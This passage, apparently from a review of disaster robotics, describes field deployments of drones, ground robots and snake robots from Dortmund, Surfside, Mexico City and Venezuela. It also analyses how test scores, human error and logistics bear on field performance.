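The German Rescue Robotics Center, based in Dortmund, has a task force of researchers and professional firefighters that trains regularly and answers real calls. Surmann and colleagues describe three deployments. The task force used drones in all three and a ground robot in only one.

In February 2021, police in Berlin asked for help in investigating a fire at a metalworking factory. The fire had released cyanide, and up to 30 centimetres of contaminated water covered the floor, which ruled out ground robots. A drone mapped the building from above, and the team used the resulting model to measure the holes in the roof and find a way in. The indoor drone had no camera that could point up, so its pilot could not have seen the hole on the way out. A second drone therefore hovered above the opening to guide it back through. Where bent metal left too little room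 to fly, the team lowered a panoramic camera into the hole on a 1.5-metre rope. This improvised method, which no ordinary flying test would have included, yielded 20 minutes of video.

Five months later, the task force went to Erftstadt, a town where floodwater had washed away houses and left many people missing. The town had no electricity or internet, so the team processed its maps in its own command vehicle. By comparing maps from two consecutive days, the team found that the water had dropped by about 40 centimetres. The water had been helping to support the edge of the washed-out ground, so the drop made a collapse more likely, and commanders pulled their crews back by 100 metres.

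The ground robot and the larger drone went unused in Erftstadt. The local responders had no experience with robots, and the commander had to decide whether one would help or only get in the way. The researchers themselves suggested most of the drone flights. Because the ground robot was never used, even an accurate test score for it would not have helped predict how this mission went.

The third deployment followed a fire in Essen in February 2022 that burned out 39 flats. On the first day, a drone weighing less than a kilogram examined five flats in a four-and-a-half-minute flight. The next day, a tracked robot mapped four flats on two floors in a total of 2 hours 45 minutes. It climbed stairs, crossed debris and squeezed past a jammed door, but its tracks tended to dig into loose ground when it turned. The researchers had made its sensor module splash-proof, which protected the electronics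 from water dripping from the ceiling.

Reinforced concrete weakened the radio signal inside the building. Surmann and colleagues estimate that the robot's Wi-Fi connection was good enough about 70% of the time. The rest of the time, the operator lost the three-dimensional view that showed how close the robot was to a wall, and had to steer over a second, more powerful radio link. The team did not try automatic navigation between marked points because they doubted that the control system could handle the loose ground. For most of the work on the lower floor, a colleague watched the robot from a safe distance, which would not be possible with a robot inside a rubble pile.

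### From the missions back to the test sites

The center has built indoor and outdoor test areas in Dortmund, including one with a shipping container and rubble. Surmann and colleagues say they base the center's scenarios on what they have learned on missions. For example, the crew of a joint exercise includes a safety officer for each robot and someone to set up the radio network. Firefighters and researchers can practise in the test areas with the same command vehicle they take to disasters.

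The center also added a simulated accident in a chemical laboratory to the German RoboCup championships in 2022 and 2023. Teams started from the command vehicle and had to get through smoke and debris, open a door, operate a valve and seal a container. Most of the tasks came from NIST's tests, but teams had to complete them as parts of one mission. The valve was a good choice, since opening one was the robot's main job at the damaged German chemical plant in 2024.

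The German championships of 2021 and 2022 also added a test of weak radio links, in which teams had to drive their robots while a device imitated a poor network. The 2021 event took place before the fire in Essen, so the organisers had anticipated a problem that later occurred in the field. The center wants to develop this into a repeatable test that could certify robots for work with limited communication. An engineer could then weaken the link in steps to find the point at which an operator loses control. In Essen, the team could only estimate afterwards how often the connection had been good enough.

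The exercises also affect what happens at a disaster. Commanders who had seen the robots in joint exercises were more likely to call for the task force. In Essen, the researchers and firefighters already knew one another's procedures, which Surmann and colleagues believe made the mission more efficient. This is a good reason to hold exercises, but it makes their results harder to use as forecasts, because a team that does well in an exercise and then at a disaster may owe part of its later success to the practice. To measure how well exercise results predict performance apart from the effect of practice, a study would have to include teams that had practised very little. Surmann and colleagues describe lessons from three missions and do not compare them with scores from the center's exercises.

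## 2014–2021: Murphy's analysis of unfamiliar conditions and human error

The German center designs its exercises around lessons from its own missions. Murphy has tried to learn from every recorded robot deployment she could find, and her 2014 book *Disaster Robotics* covers 34 disasters. She argues that tests leave out the conditions that make a disaster unfamiliar and many of the problems that arise between robots and the people using them.

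On 28 June 2021, four days after the Surfside collapse, *Champlain Towers Collapse Demonstrates Need for Disaster-Response Robots, Says Expert* (Demaitre, 2021) reported that Murphy had told IEEE Spectrum that many tests fail to reproduce the unstructured environments of real disasters. This paraphrase is weaker than the strong version of her first point, that developers test robots on what the robots can already handle, but it is the closest statement traceable to her. She told Demaitre directly that DARPA's competitions were "not asking the right questions for search and rescue". A parking garage or the Fukushima plant, where most of the structure still stands, is unlike a collapsed building or mine. Her evidence was experience rather than data. When she worked with bomb squads, for example, dirty clothes got stuck in the robots' treads.

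A test can be unrealistic without being easy, so the strong version of the claim needs evidence that organisers avoid tasks at which robots fail. The competitions and exercises provide some evidence of this, since DARPA replaced an industrial ladder with four stairs and the ICARUS engineers helped choose scenarios to suit what their machines could do.

Murphy was making a similar argument by 2003, when the US National Science Foundation described an exercise her group held with a rescue team from Indiana. The exercise was meant to expose problems that developers overlook, such as the difficulty of driving a robot while exhausted or wearing safety gloves. It also showed that robots needed controls a rescuer could master in a week.

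### Thirteen terminal failures and the 51%

In an interview with the magazine Emergency Management, Murphy said that the available data on the book's 34 disasters included 13 terminal failures, in which the robot's failure ended the mission, and that human error was responsible in about 51% of the cases. That percentage doesn't match the 13 failures she seemed to be describing, since six of 13 is 46% and seven is 54%. A share that rounds to 51% requires at least 35 failures, 18 of them caused by human error.

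In a 2021 Robohub interview, Murphy applied the 51% to all failures during disaster deployments, for every robot her group could find in use. *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies* cites the book for a figure of "over 50%" of failures. The 51% therefore probably refers to a larger set of failures that includes the 13 failures, though none of these accounts gives that set's size.

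Both estimates of the share of failures caused by human error are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a third to about two-thirds for 18 human errors in 35 failures, and from 25% to 81% for seven in 13 terminal failures. The data support the claim that people are a major source of failure, but they cannot show that people cause more than half. The 13 terminal failures in 34 disasters also do not give a failure rate, because one disaster may involve a single mission and another hundreds.

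The records also come largely from one group. By about 2014, CRASAR had taken part in 15 of 35 documented deployments and had formally analysed nine others. Its members saw things no outsider could have seen, but they were often assessing operations they had taken part in. The records also omit deployments that nobody wrote up. Even at Surfside, where Murphy spent eight days, she had trouble finding out what ground robots had done, because many agencies were involved and had to approve the release of data.

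Missing cases could raise or lower the human share of failures. Suppose 18 of 35 known failures were human errors and another 15 failures went unrecorded. The human share would fall to 36% if all 15 were mechanical, or rise to 66% if all 15 were human errors. Murphy works mainly on human factors, so she may also notice operator errors that a crew writing its own report would attribute to the robot. In the early MTBF studies, by contrast, the robots' bodies and control systems were the leading causes of failure.

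### Operator errors that begin with the designer

Murphy attributes human error more to design than to the operators. She told Emergency Management that when she analysed the errors, she found that the designer had not given the operator the information needed for a better decision. "You can only see what you can see," she said. In Discover Magazine's *After Disaster Strikes, a Robot Might Save Your Life*, she described an operator under stress, looking at a small screen in the dark, with no depth perception and no sense of which way is up. The operators in New York who kept adjusting headlights to get a better picture fit this description.

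If operators fail because they lack skill, a trial with an expert shows what the robot can do once its users have trained. But if they fail because the interface hides something important, the expert may have learned to work around the flaw, and the trial won't reveal it. NIST lets the developer choose the operator and lets that person practise, so a pass is weak evidence of how a tired firefighter would manage with the same screen.

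Murphy does not count design errors separately, and nearly any operator mistake could be classed as one, because a designer could have added a warning against it. One way to separate design errors from operator errors would be to give equally trained crews different interfaces for the same task and compare their mistakes.

Murphy also cites a 2004 experiment in which two responders sharing one robot were nine times better at finding a victim than one responder alone. Discover Magazine describes the experiment instead as comparing people who talked more with their teammates and people who talked less. Both describe practice searches, so the ninefold gain may not carry over to real rubble. But it suggests that a test with one silent operator could underestimate what a well-organised team can do.

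### Five ways in which a use can be new

In 2019 Murphy set out a taxonomy of the conditions in which people use robots. She calls a use "off-normal" if it is novel or takes place in an emergency, and novel if at least one of five things has changed. Each change can increase one or more of three demands on the people using the robot: carrying out the steps of the task (task demands), making sense of a distant place through the robot's sensors (perceptual demands), and coordinating with the robot and with one another (teamwork demands).

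| What has changed | Examples | Demands it can increase |
|---|---|---|
| The robot | A new sensor, a software update | Task, perceptual |
| The mission | A job the crew has not trained for, a new procedure | Task, teamwork |
| The robot's work envelope | A tighter space, more debris, flying at night | Task, perceptual |
| The operators | New colleagues, rusty skills, illness | Task, teamwork |
| The operators' work envelope | Gas masks, noise, an unfamiliar control screen | Perceptual |

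Murphy combines these demands in a model adapted from the psychologist Christopher Wickens. It amounts to a simple inequality. Errors become more likely when

task demands + perceptual demands + teamwork demands > the operator's capacity.

A new robot or mission increases the demands on an operator. Fatigue and worry reduce the operator's capacity to meet them, so an operator can start making mistakes on a job that was easy two days earlier. Murphy defines an emergency as an abnormal situation that the responsible authority has declared time-critical, and she says it always reduces capacity. Responders may get only three hours' sleep at a time and cannot help thinking about the victims. In her slides for a 2019 talk, *A User-Centric Perspective on Robust Autonomy in Unstructured Environments*, she called trying new things during an emergency the worst case.

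The taxonomy also implies when a test result should hold in the field. Murphy writes that if the mission is identical, the work envelope is similar and the operators are trained, rested and in good conditions, the chance of failure should be about the same as in normal use. Standard courses mostly vary the work envelope, which is only one of the five factors. Another factor can change suddenly, as it did during Hurricane Harvey in 2017, when a drone manufacturer issued a mandatory software update that contained a dangerous bug, so that earlier test results were for a different version of the drone.

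The model has no units, so a commander cannot use it to calculate whether a crew is about to exceed its capacity. The taxonomy is also very broad. Each of its five factors can be familiar or new, and 31 of the 32 combinations count as novel. A new camera and an entirely new robot each count as one change. Murphy's list is a good guide to what testers should vary, but they cannot use it to predict how much worse a robot will perform as a result.

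### A borehole in Utah

The Crandall Canyon mine disaster in Utah in August 2007 killed six miners and, later, three rescue workers. Rescuers drilled boreholes from the surface towards where they expected survivors to be. According to Donaldson, they lowered air sensors, microphones and a small, tethered tracked robot with a low-light camera. The robot had to pass down a hole 22 centimetres wide, slide down a heap of drilling waste and move through shallow water mixed with drilling fluid.

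The manufacturer, Inuktun, had built the robot for this job. Murphy normally considers it unethical to bring an untried robot to a disaster, because rescuers must not make things worse. She made an exception because the company had only combined existing technology in a new way. However, tests of the separate parts could not show how well they would work together in a flooded mine.

In her slides, Murphy notes that the robot had to navigate two distinct regions but does not break the mission down by factor. Under her taxonomy, at least the robot and its work envelope would count as new at Crandall Canyon. Task demands were higher because going down a shaft requires different actions from driving across a mine floor. Perceptual demands were also higher because the operator had to interpret an unfamiliar place through one low-light camera. Teamwork demands would have risen too, since whoever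 handled the tether at the surface had to coordinate with the driver.

Donaldson mentions no operator error at the mine, so the case illustrates the taxonomy but doesn't test it. Murphy's own example of demands exceeding capacity was another 2007 mine disaster, at Midas. She also used Midas to illustrate how the choice and mounting of sensors affect the person driving the robot.

### Tired crews at a volcano and a hurricane

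Murphy examines two deployments from 2018 in more detail. In both, CRASAR's crews flew small drones, mainly to survey damage and keep responders informed.

| | Kilauea eruption, Hawaii, May 2018 | Hurricane Michael, Florida, October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 44, including 16 at night | 80 |
| Working hours | Unpredictable, once more than 24 hours at a stretch | Early morning to sundown, with one night mission |
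| Pilots | 5, who had flown together in exercises | 11, of whom 5 were new to the CRASAR pilots |
| Operators' surroundings | Toxic gas, respirators and deafening explosions | Much less restrictive |
| Human errors | A mapping flight done three times, and an altitude limit left at the wrong setting | Mislabelled data, and two drones on overlapping routes |

On the first night at Kilauea, a pilot flew a drone model they had not used for over a month, with a new thermal camera, close to power lines that were hard to see. Interference with the drone's compass made it change direction at random, but the pilot completed the mission. Two nights later, the crew had to fly a routine mapping mission three times to get usable images. The next day, a drone hovered instead of climbing because a pilot had not reset an altitude limit from an earlier flight on the US mainland. Murphy attributes both later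 problems to lack of sleep because she saw no other change.

These events support Murphy's emphasis on fatigue, but they fit less well with the idea that more changes produce more errors. The flight with four changed factors succeeded, and the problems arose on work that had become routine. Fatigue may not fully explain the altitude limit. The pilot took some time to find the wrong setting, so the software apparently did not make the cause obvious. The designer would share the blame by the standard Murphy applied in her book.

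During the response to Hurricane Michael, two squads were mapping neighbouring areas with drones when one chose an area that overlapped the other's. The starting points they chose for their routes happened to put both drones in the overlap at the same time and altitude. The more experienced squad noticed, changed altitude and abandoned its mission. Murphy identifies the presence of another drone and one squad's inexperience as the two changes from normal conditions. Both drones worked correctly, so testing a single drone with its usual pilot could not have revealed the danger.

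Murphy describes the errors during Hurricane Michael as minor and those at Kilauea as more notable, which is debatable because the near-collision was arguably the most dangerous event in either deployment. If each deployment had two errors, as in the table, chance could also explain the difference in error rates. Four errors scattered at random over the 124 flights would put two or more at Kilauea about 45% of the time. Both deployments were also emergencies, so they offer no comparison with the same crews on an ordinary day. Murphy wrote that her group was starting to measure that difference.

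Murphy advises crews to rest, use checklists, avoid last-minute updates and practise in a warm-up area before the mission. These recommendations would be easy to test on a course. For example, a tester could run the same course with a rested crew and with one coming off a night shift, and measure how far the score drops.

### Robin Murphy's Law

Murphy's case studies led David Woods, an American researcher who studies how people work with complex machines, to formulate "Robin Murphy's Law". It holds that a deployed robot system will be less autonomous than intended, which creates or worsens a lack of ways to coordinate with the people who have to solve the problem. Woods, Tittle and colleagues (2004), in *Envisioning human-robot coordination in future operations*, partly blame developers for underestimating how much coordination their machines will need.

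The second half of the law explains why a shortfall in autonomy can cause such serious problems. Suppose a designer expects a robot to find its own way through a building and gives the operator only a map and a start button. If dust blocks the robot's sensors, the operator has to drive it without a suitable camera view or controls. A robot designed for remote control from the start might have done better.

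Recent German missions fit the first half of the law better than the second. In Essen, the team did not trust automatic navigation on loose ground, and at the chemical plant it left the robot's extra computers behind, but in both cases the operators could still drive by remote control. Teams can therefore avoid the law's worst effects by planning for autonomy to fail.

According to Murphy's slides, operators turn autonomy off, and it does not help them if it is unreliable or unpredictable. She wants autonomy to cover the whole task, "not just the easy part", and to come with its expected rates of false alarms and misses. One of her examples is the 2015 flooding on the Blanco River in Texas, when 21 people were missing along five miles of river. Volunteers' drones collected many detailed images, which researchers tried to examine with machine learning. Murphy reports that this did not work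 because the seasons and vegetation differed, which is a case of distribution shift.

In *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, Woods describes a related weakness, brittleness, as a sudden collapse in performance when events push a system to its limits. He has made this argument since 1987 and complains that others dismiss it because they believe the next technical advance will solve the problem. If performance collapses suddenly, good scores just inside the limit are little help in predicting what happens just outside it. The robot Karo, for example, climbed stairs with moderate debris but failed on similar stairs with heavy debris.

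The law is a rule of thumb drawn from cases, and neither Woods nor Murphy counts how many systems met their designers' targets. Drone mapping is at least a partial exception, because software now flies whole survey routes while a person supervises. *A Network-Based Framework for Modeling and Analyzing Human–Robot Coordination Strategies* (December 2025) uses a disaster robot as a case study to show designers how to work out, before they build a robot, what coordination it will need and how that need will change during a mission. In *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods (2025) asks the same question about software agents, which is how to design them to work with others when something disrupts the plan.

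### "The same level we were 20 years ago"

In the Robohub interview, published a week after the Surfside collapse, Murphy said of ground robots, "We're still about the same level we were 20 years ago". She had no reports from the fire department yet, but what she later learned at the site supported her. In Texas A&M Stories' *Texas A&M Rescue Robotics Expert Shares Observations From Surfside* (2021), she said she could document only one ground-robot mission and had heard of a second. Florida State University's team alone flew 169 drone missions between 25 June and 7 July.

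Both ground missions used bomb-squad robots about as high as a motorcycle and twice as wide. Their only advantage, Murphy said, was that they could enter unsafe parts of the building that were still standing. Somebody had also sent small robots that a rescuer can throw over a wall, but as far as she knew nobody used them. She saw no sign of the shoebox-sized or snake-like robots that fit into voids.

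Tom Frost of Teledyne FLIR, a manufacturer that had sent at least two robots to Surfside, was more optimistic. In the Miami Herald's *'Send the robots in first.' Unmanned devices search condo collapse*, he called such machines "exactly the right tool to send into unsafe situations". Frost had a commercial interest, but he and Murphy were also talking about different things, because a robot can be the right tool for a damaged corridor and still be far too big for the rubble beside it.

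Murphy was judging what rescuers can actually use. Laboratories had still made progress, and walking robots had improved greatly by 2021. Drones had also transformed the work on site. Murphy told Adams (2021), in *What technology can and can't do to aid first responders in Surfside*, that mapping a whole site took about a day at the World Trade Center but an hour in 2021.

Murphy attributes the difference between drones and ground robots mainly to economics. In interviews that summer, she said a ground robot cost $50,000 to $175,000 and a suitable drone $1,000 to $4,000. Hobbyists and film-makers buy drones in large numbers, which keeps prices low and makes the drones reliable. Buildings rarely collapse, so a fire department might buy a rubble robot and never use it. She told Demaitre that the public-safety market also has low profits, high risks and no central buyer.

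According to Murphy, the US Department of Justice certified suitable bomb-disposal robots and set aside enough money for every bomb squad in the country to buy one. Manufacturers then became interested in smaller robots and better controls. Police and soldiers use these robots regularly, so crews know and trust them and take them to disasters they weren't designed for. This supports her view that steady demand improves robots, but bomb disposal is easier than crawling through rubble, and money alone might not have produced the same progress in robots built for rubble.

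### Murphy's views since 2025

Murphy is openly impatient with the slow adoption of ground robots. In an interview with Donaldson for the February/March 2025 issue of Uncrewed Systems Technology, she said that after 2001 people wanted standards before they would buy ground robots, and that work on the standards was still going on. "At some point, you've just got to start using them," she said. NIST can answer that many of its tests are already standards and that buyers use them. But more deployments would also provide field results to compare with the test scores, and nobody has those results yet.

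Some developers still arrive at Murphy's exercises expecting to drive a van up to the site and find electricity and Wi-Fi. She now favours a horse-and-rider arrangement, in which a snake robot finds its own way into the debris and the operator can tell it to stop, back up or show a better view. She warns against assuming that AI will "just learn" what rescue work requires. When researchers stay out of the field, she says, it is easy to "assume your way out of a problem".

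Murphy is more hopeful about software that assesses damage from drone images, which can amount to 60 gigabytes a day after a hurricane. Her students have built a large collection of these images to train it. Texas A&M's system, CLARKE, rates the damage to each building and marks it in colour on a map. *Texas A&M disaster-response AI gains national recognition, expanded use among emergency responders* (Texas A&M Stories, 2026) reports that people from 63 agencies in 14 US states and Puerto Rico had trained on CLARKE by November 2026. This shows wide interest, but it does not show how accurate CLARKE is after a disaster unlike those in its training images.

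## 2017–2026: snake robots in collapsed buildings in Mexico City and Venezuela

In 2017, a team from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh drove a snake robot into a collapsed apartment building in Mexico City. Murphy saw no snake robots at Surfside in 2021, but the same Carnegie Mellon laboratory took some to Venezuela in 2026. The robots found no survivors in Mexico or Venezuela. Laboratory tests had shown fairly well that they could move through tight spaces, but had not covered how the team would reach a site in time or whether a camera was the best way to look for people.

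### Sixteen joints and a cable

Howie Choset, who directs Carnegie Mellon University's Biorobotics Lab, had been developing snake robots for more than 20 years by 2017. The one used in Mexico City was 2 inches (5 centimetres) thick and 37 inches (94 centimetres) long, according to the university's *Carnegie Mellon Snake Robot Used in Search for Mexico Quake Survivors* (2017). Its body had 16 modules and 16 motorised joints, and its head had lights and a video camera. A cable supplied power and commands.

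The joints bend alternately from side to side and up and down. The robot moves when a wave of bending passes along its body, and engineers usually describe such a wave with a formula of this kind:

angle of joint *n* at time *t* = *A* sin(*ωt* + *φn*)

Here *A* sets how far each joint bends, *ω* how fast it bends, and *φ* the delay between one joint and the next. The sideways and vertical joints each follow their own wave, and different combinations produce different gaits. A sideways wave alone produces a snake's ordinary undulation, which needs something to push against. Adding a vertical wave lifts parts of the body off the ground, so the robot can travel sideways like a sidewinder. If all the joints of each kind bend together, with the vertical ones a quarter of a cycle behind the sideways ones, the body forms an arc and rolls. No living snake moves like that, but rolling is useful in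 a space too wide for the robot to brace itself against the walls.

The operator has to choose among these gaits while looking through a camera that moves with the body. The Biorobotics Lab's *Search & Rescue* (2023) says that snake robots are harder to control but can reach places that tracked robots cannot. It also considers a cable essential for any ground robot in rubble, partly so that the crew can pull out a broken one. However, cables can snag, as Quince's loss at Fukushima illustrates.

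### Pipes, sand and a search dog

Xiao and Murphy's review of snake-robot tests includes a robot of this size and design, called the Modular Snake. Researchers had tested it on six set-ups. It climbed pipes by winding itself into a helix. On a chain of four plywood slopes, the steepest about 25 degrees, it failed with an aggressive form of sidewinding, took 70 seconds with a cautious form and took 35 seconds with one it had learned. On a tilting bed of sand, it climbed almost the steepest slope the sand could hold by keeping more of its body on the ground, as rattlesnakes do.

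The other three set-ups were mock-ups of tight spaces. Two of them produced only one demonstration each, and Xiao had worked on one of those two with Choset's team. The 100 or more attempts at rolling over an obstacle took place in the third. A newer snake robot, which could control the force at each joint, went through a field of pegs five times with each of five control methods.

Engineers could learn from these trials which gait to use on sand and how high an obstacle the robot could roll over, but none of the six set-ups for the Modular Snake contained wet rubble, which Murphy had already identified as a problem. After a building collapse in Cologne, she wrote in CRASAR's *Caterpillars and Snakes* (2009) that rescuers needed a snake that could work in wet, mixed debris and clean its own lens. She liked Choset's design because its smooth body gave mud and debris less to catch on than a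 chain of tracked segments would.

Choset and his students had taken part in field exercises with Murphy's group since 2003. Robohub's *Snake robot teams up with search-and-rescue dog in US* (2013) describes a staged test that year in which handlers sent dogs, each carrying a robot in a harness, through a concrete pipe into a mock collapsed building. When a dog barked at something of interest, the harness opened and the robot crawled out. The robot's camera picture rotated whenever the robot twisted, so the operators could hardly tell which way was up. The researchers wrote software that kept the image upright. Tests with the robot in plain view would probably not have revealed this problem.

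### Mexico City, September 2017

A magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck Mexico City on 19 September 2017. A local entrepreneur and the Mexican Red Cross invited the Carnegie Mellon team, which left within 24 hours. Snake-like robots had been taken to at least two earlier disasters, in Japan in 2004 and Florida in 2007, but this was the first for the Carnegie Mellon robot.

The team could not reach any site on its first night. Matt Travers, who led it, told IEEE Spectrum (2017) that access was difficult for everyone, whatever their equipment, because a crowd around an unstable building is dangerous. On Friday morning the Red Cross crew got its turn to search a collapsed apartment building and took the robot along. Authorities believed three people from the building were still missing. After watching the robot move for a couple of minutes, the rescuers picked places among the fallen slabs where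 they wanted to use it.

The robot sent back video from both of its passes. *Snake Robot Urban Search After the 2017 Mexico City Earthquake* (Whitman, Zevallos and colleagues, 2018) reports that it gave a view into two voids that ordinary search cameras could not reach, and that the team confirmed an open area inside was unoccupied. Travers compared the robot with the rescuers' nearest equivalent, a camera on a stick. That camera cannot look round a bend, so the robot clearly added something by that comparison.

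Two successful passes by the same robot and crew in the same building are very little evidence of reliability, however.

The robot did not enter another structure. The team spent Friday, Saturday and Sunday with the same Red Cross crew and visited several other sites where the authorities thought the robot might help. Travers called it "a lot of 'hurry up and wait'". The crew used its main search tools, a steel plunger for banging on concrete and microphones for listening to the response, only twice in those three days. The robot was therefore used half as often as the standard equipment, so its one outing in three days is a much better record than it first appears.

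Whitman and colleagues also ran into limitations of the robot itself. Those that team members described publicly were mostly missing features. Travers wanted gas sensors to detect leaks, and microphones and speakers to find trapped people and talk to them. Choset noted that the robot was more than ten years old. Bright light also made the video hard to see. Someone had to shade the laptop screen, according to *Serpentine Synergy* (2024), which describes a different snake robot. An afternoon of outdoor practice would probably have exposed that problem.

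CRASAR, the group Murphy directed, later named the snake robot its Ground Rescue Robot of the Year. Choset had long been involved with the group, so the award is weak evidence of the robot's merits. The CMU Robotics Institute reported that the same awards honoured a drone model that had made 325 flights after two hurricanes in 2017, so the two winners had very different amounts of field experience.

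### A camera among dogs and microphones

The team had expected the camera to be the robot's most useful feature. On site, Travers saw that rescuers relied mainly on dogs and microphones, because smell and sound pass through concrete much better than light. He said this was obvious once he had seen it but might not have been before.

How well a robot has to move depends on its sensor. A robot with a camera must get far enough into a void to have a clear line of sight to the person. If it stops one slab short, the operator sees only concrete. A microphone in the same position might still pick up a voice or knocking, and would be closer to the sound than any microphone on the surface. A test that counts only whether the robot reaches the end of a passage would record both cases as failures.

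There were still reasons to use a camera, since an unconscious person makes no noise and a dog's bark does not show whether there is a way in. The 2013 exercise sensibly used a dog to choose the place and a camera to inspect it. But neither that exercise nor the tests of movement compared how well a camera and a microphone find people. An organiser could do that by hiding dummies in a rubble pile, having some of them make sounds, and sending in the same robot with each sensor in turn.

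### Venezuela, June and July 2026

Two earthquakes struck northern Venezuela on 24 June 2026 and killed more than 5,000 people. Beatriz Gonzalez, a Venezuelan living in Atlanta, asked the chatbot Grok who could help, and it directed her to an article about the robot in Mexico City. She then emailed Choset (Stepler, 2026, *‘Snakebots’ assist Venezuelan earthquake victims*). Within 24 hours of her request, the team and its robots were in Miami, waiting for a flight.

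The researchers worked in La Guaira, one of the worst-hit areas, between 30 June and 3 July. They searched several sites with the Venezuelan and Colombian Red Cross, a Mexican volunteer rescue team and others, but found no survivors. Darwin Mick drove the robot and repaired it during searches inside collapsed buildings. Nico Zevallos-Roberts, who speaks Spanish and had also been in Mexico City, dealt with responders and families.

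Carnegie Mellon University's *Snake Robots Support Earthquake Search and Rescue in Venezuela* acknowledges "equipment failures" and says that the mission tested the limits of the robots, but does not give the number of runs or voids or say what broke, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate. Some of the failures were repairable, but the repairs required one of the robot's developers to be there, so they are little evidence of how a fire crew would have managed with the same machine.

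The university puts as much emphasis on logistics, power, communications and transport as on the robots. A robot powered through a cable, for example, needs a working electricity supply. Other accounts of the disaster describe transport and fuel problems that help explain this emphasis. Caracas Chronicles' *Venezuelans Search for Survivors With the Only Help Available* (2026) reports that the main airport had earthquake damage and that some foreign rescue teams were still waiting in Madrid for a flight. *Venezuelans scour collapsed buildings by hand while government machinery stands unused* (Saltman, Soares and Araujo, 2026) reports that nearly a week after the earthquakes, a government excavator stood idle for lack of petrol while people dug by hand.

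### What had changed in nine years

Sensors are the clearest example of a lesson from Mexico City that had not visibly been applied in the field. By 2023 the Biorobotics Lab was offering a two-way speaker and microphone as an option for its snake robots, yet accounts of the Venezuelan mission mention only a camera, with no microphone or gas sensor. The team may have carried more than the press reported, but reporters would probably have mentioned a microphone that could hear into the rubble. Rescuers did still use sound. Zahniser's *USAR Teams Rescue Victims from Collapsed Structures in Venezuela* reports that a Los Angeles County team brought dogs and listening devices to a collapsed ten-storey building on 28 June.

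The team also took longer to reach the disaster than in 2017. Its robot entered the building in Mexico City about three days after the earthquake, but its work in Venezuela began six days after. Choset had told IEEE Spectrum that he wanted the laboratory put on a list so that rescuers would think of it much sooner. Nine years later, the request came from a private citizen who had searched the internet. Carnegie Mellon University does not give the date of Gonzalez's message, so it is unclear how much of the delay came before it and how much from waiting for a flight. The team's readiness does not seem to have been the problem, since it was on its way within about a day both times.

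An older project page, the CMU Robotics Institute's *Search and Rescue*, says that the chance of finding anyone alive falls to nearly zero after 48 hours. A team that needs a day to leave and most of another to travel would have to receive the call almost immediately to arrive within that time. But on 2 July, while the Carnegie Mellon team was in the country, rescuers pulled a security guard alive from a basement in the same region after eight days, AP reported in *Venezuelan security guard pulled alive from earthquake basement rubble after 8 days* (2026).

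Access did improve. The robots searched several sites in three days in Venezuela, compared with one building in the same time in Mexico City. The destruction in Venezuela left far more buildings to search, which may explain part of the difference.

In the intervening years, the laboratory also worked on uses other than rescue. In 2021 it was developing a submersible snake robot, which Carnegie Mellon University said would be useful to the armed forces and for inspecting underwater pipes and oil rigs. Those customers need regular inspections, whereas rescuers had called on the snake robot once, which fits Murphy's explanation that rescue robots lack a steady market.

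| Type of problem | Mexico City, 2017 | Venezuela, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Ageing robot, but two completed passes | Equipment failures, some repaired during searches |
| Sensor | Camera only, though rescuers wanted sound | Only a camera mentioned |
| Access | No site on the first night, then one building in three days | Several sites in three days |
| Power and transport | Little reported | Wait for a flight, and shortages in the disaster area |
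| Timing | First search after about three days | Work began after six days |

A bench test could have revealed some of the machine failures, and a well-designed exercise could have compared the sensors. The rest depended on rescue organisations, airlines and fuel supplies. A hypothetical example shows how much these can matter. Suppose a team gets into a building on one day in three, as in Mexico City, and its robot works on 90% of those days. The robot then does useful work on 30% of days. Raising its reliability to 99% would increase that to 33%, while getting into a building on two days in three would increase it to 60%.

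Choset instead said that the Venezuela mission had exposed fundamental research problems that only universities could solve. That may be true of movement and control in rubble, but getting onto an international call-out list is not a research problem. In 2018 he had described the difficulty more broadly: "Making robots work is hard. Making them relevant to rescue workers may be harder."

### Searching a void and finding nobody

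The number of survivors found is a poor measure of the snake robot, as it is of other ground robots, because it cannot distinguish a good robot from a bad one after only a few searches. If 1% of voids contain a survivor, a perfect robot that inspects two voids will find nobody 98% of the time, and a robot that misses half the survivors will find nobody 99% of the time. After ten voids, the figures are 90% and 95%. The perfect robot would have to search 299 voids to have a 95% chance of finding at least one survivor.

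An empty void can still be a useful result. Venezuela's government said on 28 June that more than 770 buildings had wholly or partly collapsed, according to PBS's *Teams scramble to locate survivors 4 days after Venezuela earthquakes*. With too few crews for so many buildings, ruling out one place lets rescuers go to another. How far they can rule it out depends on the robot's chance of showing a person who is there. If *p* is the chance, before the search, that the void holds someone, and *d* is the robot's chance of detecting that person, then after a search that finds nobody

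chance that someone is still there = *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

Suppose a crew estimates a 20% chance that someone is trapped in the area being searched. If the robot detects 90% of trapped people, a search that finds nobody lowers that chance to 2.4%. If it detects only half, the chance is still 11%.

Suppose the crew has time to dig at only one of two such voids, each with a 20% chance of holding someone. Without a robot, the crew has a 20% chance of reaching a person. If it first sends a robot into one void, digs there if the robot shows somebody, and otherwise digs at the other, the chance rises to 34% with the better robot and 28% with the poorer one. This assumes that the robot never raises a false alarm and that the search takes no time away from digging.

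Nobody has published *d* for the snake robot in either deployment, though an exercise with hidden dummies could measure it. The overlooked video frame in New York showed that people can miss a victim even when the robot is in the right place. Wrongly reporting that a void is empty is most dangerous at the end of a search. Travers explained that crews bring in heavy machinery once they stop looking for survivors, so the mistake could contribute to someone's death.

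The result also applies only to the space the camera saw. In Mexico City, the team showed that no one was in one open area, but did not learn where the three missing people were. Families may value even a partial answer. Choset told Stepler that he had sat outside a building in La Guaira with a woman who did not know whether her husband was alive.

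## 2019–2026: measuring how well tests predict the behaviour of robots that learn

Field results for snake robots are scarce because each one requires an operator and a building that has just collapsed. A robot whose control program has learned from data can repeat a task hundreds of times, both in a computer simulation and in a real room. Researchers can therefore collect a test score and a real result for each of several systems, which rescue robotics has lacked. Since 2019 they have used these pairs to measure directly how well test scores predict real results. In these studies, none of which took place in rubble, simulations often ranked control programs correctly but predicted their success rates much less well.

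### Pairing the scores

A control program turns camera images and other sensor readings into commands for the motors. To find out whether a simulation predicts reality, an investigator runs several programs in both settings from the same starting points. Each program *i* then has a simulated success rate *sᵢ* and a real one *fᵢ*. The usual measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation,

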